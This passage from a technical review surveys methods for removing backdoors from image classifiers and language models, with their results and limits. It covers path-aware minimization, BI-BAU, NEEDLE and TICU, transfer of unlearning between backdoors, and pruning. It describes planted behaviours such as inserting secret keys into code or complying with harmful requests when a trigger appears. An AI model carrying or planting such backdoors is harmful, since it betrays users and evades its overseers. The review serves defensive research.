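Both repairs reduce the attack success rate to zero. But after repair A, the backdoor returns if retraining raises the weight by a little over 2, while after repair B the weight has to rise by more than 8.

The published repairs resembled A, with the attack success rate (ASR) recovering to over 20% once the attacker's weights made up more than half of the mixture. After the true-trigger repair, ASR stayed at or below 2% until the attacker's weights made up more than 80%. The backdoor also stayed off in all mixtures of the true-trigger repair with each of the other repairs. Min and colleagues conclude that all the repairs reach the same region of low ASR, but that the usual ones stop near its edge.

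Performance on clean images was almost constant along the line from the attacker's weights to the repaired ones, so training on clean data does little to move the weights further along it. The results for feature shift tuning suggest that moving them in some other direction may not help either.

### Path-aware minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, path-aware minimization (PAM), trains the repaired network as if it were closer to the attacker's. It uses clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. Each update first takes a step of length ρ from the current weights θ toward the attacker's weights θ_orig:

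θ̃ = θ + ρ · (θ_orig − θ) / ‖θ_orig − θ‖₂

It then calculates the gradient at θ̃ and applies it to θ:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇*L*(θ̃)

where η is the learning rate. In the one-weight example, ordinary training has little to correct once the weight is below 2, because the trigger no longer works. With ρ = 3, PAM at a weight of 0 calculates the gradient at 3, where the trigger does work, so it keeps lowering the weight until it reaches −1.

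Combining BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM's step did not keep the backdoor from coming back, and the attack success rate returned to between 92% and 100%. The direction of the step therefore seems to matter, since FT-SAM steps in a direction that raises the loss rather than toward the attacker's weights.

The table gives PAM's averages at 5% poisoning, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining |
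|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57 | 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14 | 92.38 | 1.23 | 4.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60 | 87.76 | 1.43 | 4.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83 | 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10 | 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 |

The loss of accuracy was about two points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Min and colleagues describe it as about two points, which is right only for CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the success rate of the SSBA attack also returned to 14.26%.

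The best evidence for their explanation is that the backdoor became harder to restore when a larger ρ pushed the network further from the attacker's weights. Against the Blended attack, the attack success rate after retraining was 33.29% with ρ = 0.1, 10.06% with ρ = 0.3 and 0.30% with ρ = 0.9. Accuracy before retraining fell from 94.03% to 91.99% as ρ increased.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a larger ρ for BadNets and the label-consistent attack than for the other two attacks. For practical use, they suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold, such as 92%.

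### Complete unlearning as forgetting

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the developers of FT-SAM) defines the goal of a repair in terms of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an earlier skill when it learns a new one. This is normally a nuisance, but here the aim is to make the network forget the backdoor and nothing else.

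They treat the network's history as three tasks in sequence: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the unlearning. Unlearning is complete if

*f*_repaired(*x*) = *f*_clean(*x*)

for every clean image and every triggered image *x*, where *f*_clean is the network after the ordinary task alone. In reality a network learns the first two tasks together. To justify separating them, the paper trained a ResNet-18 on the ordinary task and BadNets in either order and ended with similar accuracy and ASR.

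To derive conditions for complete unlearning, the paper assumes that the network's output changes linearly with its weights. Let *b* be the change in weights that the backdoor caused, *u* the change that the repair causes and *g*(*x*) the gradient of the output for image *x*. The repaired network then differs from the clean one by

*g*(*x*) · (*b* + *u*)

This is zero if *u* = −*b*. The repair should therefore point opposite to the backdoor's change and at right angles to the directions that matter for the ordinary task. If the clean weights are (3, 0) and the backdoor changes them to (3, 2), the ideal repair adds (0, −2). If the backdoor also changed the first weight, reversing the backdoor means altering a weight that clean images use, and any error in the repair's direction can lower accuracy.

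Zhu and colleagues call these conditions necessary, but their derivation shows only that *u* = −*b* is sufficient. A repair could satisfy the definition and also change a third weight that affects none of these images. The definition also doesn't rule out a backdoor that returns easily, because it concerns only the network's outputs, and two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training.

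### BI-BAU and its results

The paper's method, blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning (BI-BAU), alternates between two steps. It first searches for a small change to each clean image that fools the original backdoored network but leaves the image recognizable to the network under repair. The search also favors changes that shift the image's features in the backdoor's direction. BI-BAU then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly, with two penalties on the distance from the attacker's weights:

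γ₁ / (1 + *d*_u) + γ₂ · *d*_c

Both *d*_u and *d*_c are squared distances, but *d*_u gives more weight to parameters that matter for the altered images, and *d*_c to those that matter for clean images. If *d*_u rises from 0 to 9, the first penalty falls to a tenth of its original value, which pushes training to change parameters linked to the backdoor. The second penalty protects clean accuracy, as does a similar term in Fisher-information-guided purification.

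Zhu and colleagues repeated the retraining test with ten attacks, including clean-label attacks and attacks designed to mix clean and triggered features. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. BI-BAU's figures are for the version that isn't given the target class.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – |
| True trigger | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
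| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 84.59 | 27.22 | 52.98 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |

BI-BAU came close to the true-trigger repair, but it lowered accuracy by six points, twice as much as the true-trigger repair did. Its worst result was on SIG, whose ASR returned to 33.77%. The true-trigger repair surprisingly failed on Refool, whose ASR rose from 2.6% to 70.8%, so knowing the exact trigger evidently doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will stay away.

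In a separate test on four attacks, the average attack success rate after retraining was 5.50% with the full BI-BAU method and 65.67% with the same adversarial training but without BI-BAU's additional terms, which steer the repair against the backdoor. These terms accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

Some results from Zhu and colleagues' newer test contradict those of Min and colleagues. After ANP, retraining brought the ASR of BadNets back to only 3.6% in Zhu's test, but to 100% in Min's. After PAM, it returned to 58.1% in Zhu's test and 3.9% in Min's. ANP probably deleted more neurons in Zhu's test, since it reduced accuracy by almost four points there and by 0.3 in Min's. The retraining may have differed too. Zhu and colleagues give the share of clean images as 0.02% of the training data, or ten images, while Min and colleagues used about 2%. The 0.02% could be a misprint, but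 if it is correct, Zhu's test was much harsher. Zhu and colleagues write that clean networks resisted the retraining, but they don't list those networks' scores beside those of the repaired networks, which makes an ASR of 12.48% hard to judge.

BI-BAU performed less well on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 47.82% to 36.29%, and the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 4.44% to 31.91% after retraining. Against two CIFAR-10 attacks designed to make the features of triggered and clean inputs similar, retraining brought ASR back to only 7.70%, but the repair had lowered accuracy by 17.6 points. The reported results also depend on matching settings such as the learning rate to the type of attack.

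### Comparing activations instead of retraining

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for leftover backdoors without retraining. They selected the neurons that responded most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered images across three networks. For each layer, they calculated

(*S*_repaired − *S*_clean) / (1 − *S*_clean)

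where *S* is a network's similarity to the backdoored one, and averaged the results. This backdoor existence coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. If the similarities are 0.8 for the repaired network and 0.3 for the clean one, it is about 0.71. The coefficient stayed high in repaired networks whose ASR had fallen almost to zero.

However, activation similarity doesn't reliably predict whether retraining will restore the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues calculated a rescaled version of this measure, on which a clean network scores about 0.12 and a backdoored one about 0.88. For the BadNets attack, the network scored 0.17 after SAU and 0.62 after ANP, yet retraining restored the attack success rate to 96.9% after SAU and only 3.6% after ANP. Some of these figures may come from separate runs, but a gap this large suggests that activation similarity and ease of relearning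 are different properties.

### When the retraining test matters

An attacker who can add triggered images to a network's training data could plant a new backdoor, whether or not remnants of the old one survive. Min and colleagues acknowledge that changing a repaired network's weights is unrealistic for an attacker, and they use retraining mainly to measure what a repair has left behind. The remnants also seem to save the attacker little effort. By Min and colleagues' figures, five BadNets images restored the old backdoor, but ten would have had a significant effect on a clean network, and an attacker who can insert five images can probably insert ten.

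The test matters more when a repaired network is later fine-tuned on data that nobody has checked. A company might download a network, repair it and then adapt it with pictures collected from the web. If those pictures come from the same source as the original training data, a few may still carry the trigger without the attacker doing anything more. When triggered images made up 0.5% of the retraining data in the BadNets test, the backdoor returned in most of the repaired networks, but the network that had never been backdoored did not learn it. Clean data can also bring back part of a backdoor, as happened when ordinary fine-tuning followed the weight resets in two-stage backdoor defense. Both Min and colleagues and Zhu, Liang and Wu report that attackers can reactivate backdoors in repaired networks without changing the weights.

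A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run the retraining test on a suspect network. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor in one's own network. The defender could then test that backdoor instead, but the result might not apply to the attacker's backdoor, because results can differ between attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks repaired with BI-BAU had an attack success rate of 0.98% after retraining with BadNets images and 96.72% after retraining with SIG images.

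## Removing backdoors from language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a list of classes, so a backdoor can make it switch to French, insult the user or insert a secret key into code. Fine-tuning on clean text often fails to remove these backdoors, as it does in image classifiers. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that training a model to ignore one known trigger can also suppress some, but not all, backdoors with other triggers. Pruning has been much less effective.

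### What changes when the output is text

A classifier's output can be compared directly with the target class, but generated text needs a rule for deciding whether it shows the planted behavior. Bouger and colleagues used a different rule for each type of backdoor. They searched for an exact sentence, checked that every letter was a capital, ran a language identification program, or used a sentiment classifier to check whether the text was negative.

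A model can meet the criterion for a successful attack without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests. In one 12-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 79% with the trigger, but the model also complied with 45% of harmful requests without it.

For language models, researchers use scores on general benchmarks in place of clean accuracy. The most common benchmark is MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25%. These benchmarks don't measure whether a repair has made the model more likely to help with harmful requests, so some researchers test that separately.

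The parts to prune also differ. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other words in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A defender can remove attention heads, feed-forward neurons or entire feed-forward networks, or set individual weights to zero.

### Fine-tuning with and without the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that standard safety training can leave planted behavior in place. Fine-tuning on harmless text has since given similar results. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4B models, Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Before any repair, the average attack success rate was about 99%.

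The researchers compared five repairs, including CROW, which adds a penalty to clean fine-tuning that keeps activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model, uses the resulting weight changes to find suspicious components, and fine-tunes the model after suppressing them. Neither method requires knowing the attacker's trigger. Another repair inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give its normal answers. NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, edits the weights directly. The table gives average percentages, and a negative loss means benchmark scores rose.

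| Repair | Uses the trigger? | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: benchmark loss | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3 | −0.8 | 65.4 | −2.0 |
| CROW | No | 5.0 | 14.8 | 63.3 | 4.5 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6 | −1.6 | 27.8 | −3.9 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | Yes | 29.4 | −0.7 | 29.6 | −1.9 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

Fine-tuning with the trigger left an average ASR of 29%, but its effect depended on the type of backdoor. ASR fell to 1% or less on the four backdoors that produce an insult or a refusal, and stayed between 84% and 91.5% on the two that insert a secret key into code. The training prompts came from a general collection of instructions, while the code backdoors respond to programming requests, so the models had probably learned to ignore the trigger only in the kind of prompt they were trained on.

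NEEDLE looks for a direction *b* in the model's activations that separates responses to triggered prompts from ordinary ones. It then changes the weight matrices *W* that write to those activations so that they no longer write anything along *b*:

*W*_new = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

Here *u* is the part of *b* at right angles to the directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. Suppose *b* is (0.8, 0.6) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), so *u* is (0, 0.6). A column (1, 2) of *W* has a component of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 along *b*. The edit changes the column to (1, −1.33), which reduces its component along *b* to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and keeps its component along the refusal direction at 1.

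This protection matters because the two kinds of direction overlap. When Kim and colleagues removed *b* from Gemma without protecting refusals, the share of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points for one backdoor, versus 5.8 with the full method. The backdoor therefore shared a direction with behavior that had to be preserved. This is evidence against the idea that backdoors occupy unimportant parts of a network. NEEDLE was least effective against backdoors that make the model refuse, leaving an ASR of up to 15.5%.

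### Removing one backdoor weakens others

Bouger and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to ignore one trigger also becomes less responsive to triggers it doesn't see during the repair. They planted eight backdoors together in Llama-3.1-8B and three other Llama and Qwen models with 1B to 8B parameters:

| Type | Planted behavior |
|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French, or in German |
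| Sentiment | Describe something positive, or something negative |
| Fixed text | Write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write only in capitals, or only in lowercase |

Each trigger consists of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. To plant the backdoors, the researchers took educational web pages, cut some off after 25 to 50 words, and added a trigger followed by the planted behavior. Each backdoor appeared in 1% of the examples, and the researchers trained the models for 50 steps.

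The removal data also consisted of web pages, 1% of which again contained a trigger. This time the original text continued after the trigger, so the model learned to ignore it. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time, starting each time from the same backdoored model and training for 20 steps (about 84 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes). They then added each of the eight triggers to 1,000 new texts, had the model generate 25 tokens and measured each trigger's ASR. A control model received the same training without any triggers.

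In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. Most effects worked in both directions, but removing the fixed-text backdoors weakened some of the others, while their own average ASR stayed near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other types. The control kept all its backdoors, so further training on clean text doesn't explain these effects.

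In separate tests that removed either the French or the positive-sentiment backdoor, the average attack success rate of the other seven backdoors fell quickly as the share of triggered texts rose, then leveled off. Removal also transferred more to the other backdoors when the learning rate was higher.

To explain why some removals transfer and others don't, Bouger and colleagues compared how they change the model's activations. For each attention head and feed-forward component ℓ, they measured the average distance *d*(ℓ) between its activations before and after a removal, on texts containing the trigger of interest. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) between removals *i* and *j* is

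CASD = Σ_ℓ |*d*ᵢ(ℓ) − *d*ⱼ(ℓ)|

Suppose a model has three components, and directly removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on the same texts, the CASD is 0.3. If removing the "Bob" backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.4 and 0, the CASD is 1.1.

Transfer usually occurred when CASD was low. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate (ASR) averaged 0.93 across the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. ASR tended to stay high until CASD fell to a certain level, then dropped sharply.

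This correlation doesn't establish that similar changes cause the transfer. CASD uses activations on triggered texts, and a model that has stopped answering in French will have activations more like those of a model trained not to. A low CASD may therefore partly result from the backdoor's removal. CASD also doesn't measure direction, so two removals that shift a component equally far in opposite directions have a CASD of zero. A defender can't calculate it for an unknown trigger, because it requires both the trigger and a successful removal for comparison.

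The removals had little effect on general capability. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on MMLU with all eight backdoors and between 62.1 and 62.7 after the removals, compared with 62.8 for the control.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose using this transfer as a defense. A developer could plant known backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker has planted. Someone who receives a finished model could plant new backdoors and then remove them. Removing the planted backdoors would itself be the repair, unlike in Wu and Wang's approach, which would use a known backdoor only to tune a repair.

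Bouger and colleagues didn't test this defense. In their main experiments, they planted all the backdoors at the same time with the same kind of trigger, whereas a defender would have to plant one after the attacker, without knowing what the attacker chose. Their closest evidence comes from the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, before Bouger and colleagues added six more. In the 8B model, removing the lowercase backdoor reduced the ASR of both language backdoors, so removing one backdoor can weaken others planted at an earlier stage of training.

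Transfer to a different kind of trigger is less certain, because the models may have learned to ignore any three rare words in the middle of a text. Bouger and colleagues tested one alternative by replacing the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors and suggest that a pair with stronger transfer, such as French and letter case, would have been a better test.

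How well the defense works also depends on the planted behavior. Removing other types of backdoors hardly affected those that produce a fixed sentence. Many attacks use this type, including the insults and refusals in the tests by Kim and colleagues. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who expects the defense could also choose a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes.

Planting backdoors can also lower a model's score more than removing them does. When the researchers planted the backdoors, Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 60.3 to 54.0. The paper's text states that every version scored within half a point of its original model, but its own tables contradict this. The paper attributes the drop to the extra training on web pages, which is plausible, but the researchers didn't train a model on the same pages without planting backdoors.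 Whichever caused the drop, someone who repaired a finished model this way would lose those points, even if the model had no backdoor to begin with.

### Pairs of texts with and without the trigger

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) presents TICU, a method for removing backdoors from language models that classify text. TICU trains the model to treat a text the same way whether or not it contains the trigger. It is one of the unlearning methods that train against a reconstructed trigger.

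Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on triggered texts with the attacker's label, can redirect the trigger to another wrong class. Suppose a model sorts news into four topics. Given a sports story with the trigger, it assigns a probability of 0.90 to the target class "World", 0.06 to "Business", 0.03 to "Sports" and 0.01 to "Science". Gradient ascent lowers the score for "World" in proportion to 1 − 0.90 and raises each other score in proportion to that class's probability. The score for "Business" therefore rises twice as much as the score for "Sports", the correct class. The trigger may end up sending stories to "Business", which the attack success rate (ASR) for "World" would not detect.

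TICU takes each clean text *x*, adds the trigger to make *x*ᵗ, and minimizes

*L*_clean + *L*_pred + 0.1 · *L*_rep + 0.05 · *L*_reg

- *L*_clean is the cross-entropy on the clean texts.
- *L*_pred = KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*), where *p* and *q* are the model's class probabilities for *x* and *x*ᵗ.
- *L*_rep = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x*ᵗ)), where *h* is the model's internal representation of a text.
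- *L*_reg = ‖θ − θ_backdoored‖² penalizes changes to the weights.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. If the trigger changes the model's probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), *L*_pred is 3.52. If it changes them only to (0.8, 0.2), *L*_pred is 0.08. The penalty applies whichever class the trigger favors, so moving the trigger's effect to another class doesn't avoid it.

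Chapagain and colleagues tested five models, from DistilBERT (66 million parameters) to three 7B models, on film reviews, hate speech and news. The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase, or a rare sentence structure produced by paraphrasing. Besides attack success rate (ASR), they measured accuracy on triggered texts and compared it with the accuracy of a model retrained only on clean data. The table shows some of the results in percent.

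| Model and task | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered accuracy after | Triggered accuracy, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, film reviews | Rare words | 91.3 | 9.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-2 7B, film reviews | Sentence structure | 93.1 | 20.0 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| BERT, hate speech | Sentence structure | 99.7 | 47.6 | 74.7 | 74.8 |
| Mistral 7B, news | Rare words | 94.3 | 14.7 | 86.8 | 91.2 |
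| Mistral 7B, news | Sentence structure | 99.8 | 69.1 | 46.8 | 78.5 |

BERT's remaining attack success rate of 47.6% is probably due to the paraphrases, which make the texts hard to classify even without a backdoor. The retrained model got just as many of these texts wrong. Mistral's result on news is a failure, because its accuracy was almost 32 points below the retrained model's.

TICU beat the strongest competing method in 30 of 45 settings when measured by the gap in triggered accuracy, but in only 17 when measured by attack success rate. Clean accuracy hardly changed for BERT and fell by one to two points for Llama-2 on film reviews.

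The penalty on weight changes had the largest effect of any term. Removing it raised the ASR of the rare-word attack on the Qwen2 7B news classifier from 9.3% to 40.9%. This is surprising, since the penalty keeps the model close to the attacker's weights, and methods for image classifiers often work by moving the model away from them. Chapagain and colleagues say the penalty stabilizes training and prevents the trigger from shifting to other classes, but they don't test this explanation separately.

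TICU requires detailed information about the trigger. It gets this by running a detector called CUBE, which looks for small clusters of unusual examples in the training data, and then extracting frequent words, phrases or sentence structures from the examples CUBE flags. A defender who has only the finished model and a clean dataset can't do this. The paper doesn't measure how accurately CUBE found the poisoned examples, so a poor result could come from either the detector or the repair.

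### Pruning heads, layers and weights

Hughes and colleagues expected backdoors to occupy a small part of a language model and general knowledge to be spread widely, in which case pruning should remove the backdoor first. They pruned models with 1B to 70B parameters, removing attention heads, feed-forward layers, weights of small magnitude, or weights chosen at random. These are approximate averages with half of the chosen components removed:

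| Backdoor and pruning | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests, no pruning | 21% | 58% |
| – attention heads | 10% | 43–45% |
| – feed-forward layers | 7% | 43–45% |
| – single weights | 2% | 30% |
| Negative sentiment, no pruning | 46% | 58% |
| – attention heads or feed-forward layers | 26% | 44% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for the first backdoor because its ASR fell faster than MMLU accuracy, but the evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a fall from 58% to 44% is a loss of over 40% of the models' score above chance, while pruning heads roughly halved the ASR. A damaged model may also fail to give useful answers to harmful requests even if the backdoor survives. The initial ASR was also only 21%, which left little room to measure an improvement.

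With 90% of the components removed, the attack success rate for negative sentiment rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. The paper treats this as a stronger backdoor, but the language model that judged the outputs may have classified broken text as negative. Ruling this out would require a comparison with untriggered prompts. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose which heads and layers to remove, so these results don't test any particular measure of importance.

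*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, by Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), tests pruning on BERT models that classify film reviews. Although the title refers to LLMs, BERT is small by current standards. For each attention head, the researchers added up the size of the loss gradient on clean text. They pruned the heads with the smallest totals until accuracy fell to 85%, then fine-tuned the pruned model. The table gives percentages, with clean accuracy in brackets.

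| Repair | ASR, sentence-structure trigger | ASR, writing-style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 (91.9) | 35.4 (92.3) |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4 (91.5) | 28.2 (91.3) |
| Pruning by gradient on clean text | 31.7 (91.6) | 30.3 (91.3) |
| Pruning by a learned policy | 35.5 (92.7) | 28.1 (92.8) |

Pruning improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but raising the learning rate worked about as well without removing any heads. Measuring each head's importance on clean text therefore helped little, if at all, in locating the backdoor. The remaining ASRs are also hard to interpret, because in the later TICU experiments a BERT model retrained without poisoned reviews still misclassified about a quarter of the reviews with the paraphrased sentence structure.

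Researchers can find the attention heads involved in a backdoor more easily if they use the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) pruned heads whose attention shifted abnormally in backdoored models. This raised accuracy on poisoned film reviews by up to 22.29%, although the purpose was to study the backdoor rather than repair the model. Bouger and colleagues also cite work by Yu and colleagues (2025) in which switching off about 3% of heads could suppress the planted behavior.

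The attention heads that a backdoor trigger activates may also be used on clean text. According to Bouger and colleagues, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that in the Gaperon models, the heads activated by a language-switching trigger largely overlap with the ones that normally determine the output language. A defender who pruned the heads that mattered least for clean text could easily miss the ones the trigger activates.

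### How the evidence compares with image classifiers

Most of the language models in these tests have 1 billion to 8 billion weights, far more than the image classifiers. But the attacks are less varied, and most repairs use information about the trigger.

| Method | Model size | Triggers tested | What the defender knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from removing one backdoor | 1–8B | Three rare words; one series of emojis | One trigger, but not the others |
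| TICU | 66M–7B | Rare words, a phrase, a sentence structure | An estimate from the poisoned data |
| NEEDLE | Mainly 4B | Two types of inserted text | The exact trigger |
| Pruning heads by gradient | BERT | A sentence structure, a writing style | Nothing |

Bouger and colleagues come closest to showing that a defender can remove a backdoor from a large model without knowing its trigger. Their removal data contained only one of the eight triggers, but the other seven had almost the same form. By contrast, tests on image classifiers cover patches, blended pictures, distortions and triggers that change with every image, often with the same defense settings for all. CROW, a repair for language models that doesn't use the trigger at all, left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5% on one 4B model and 63% on another.

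Neither Bouger and colleagues nor the TICU paper ran the retraining test on the repaired models. The test would be especially relevant to TICU because this method keeps the model's weights close to the attacker's, and Min and colleagues found that image classifiers repaired that way easily regained their backdoors.
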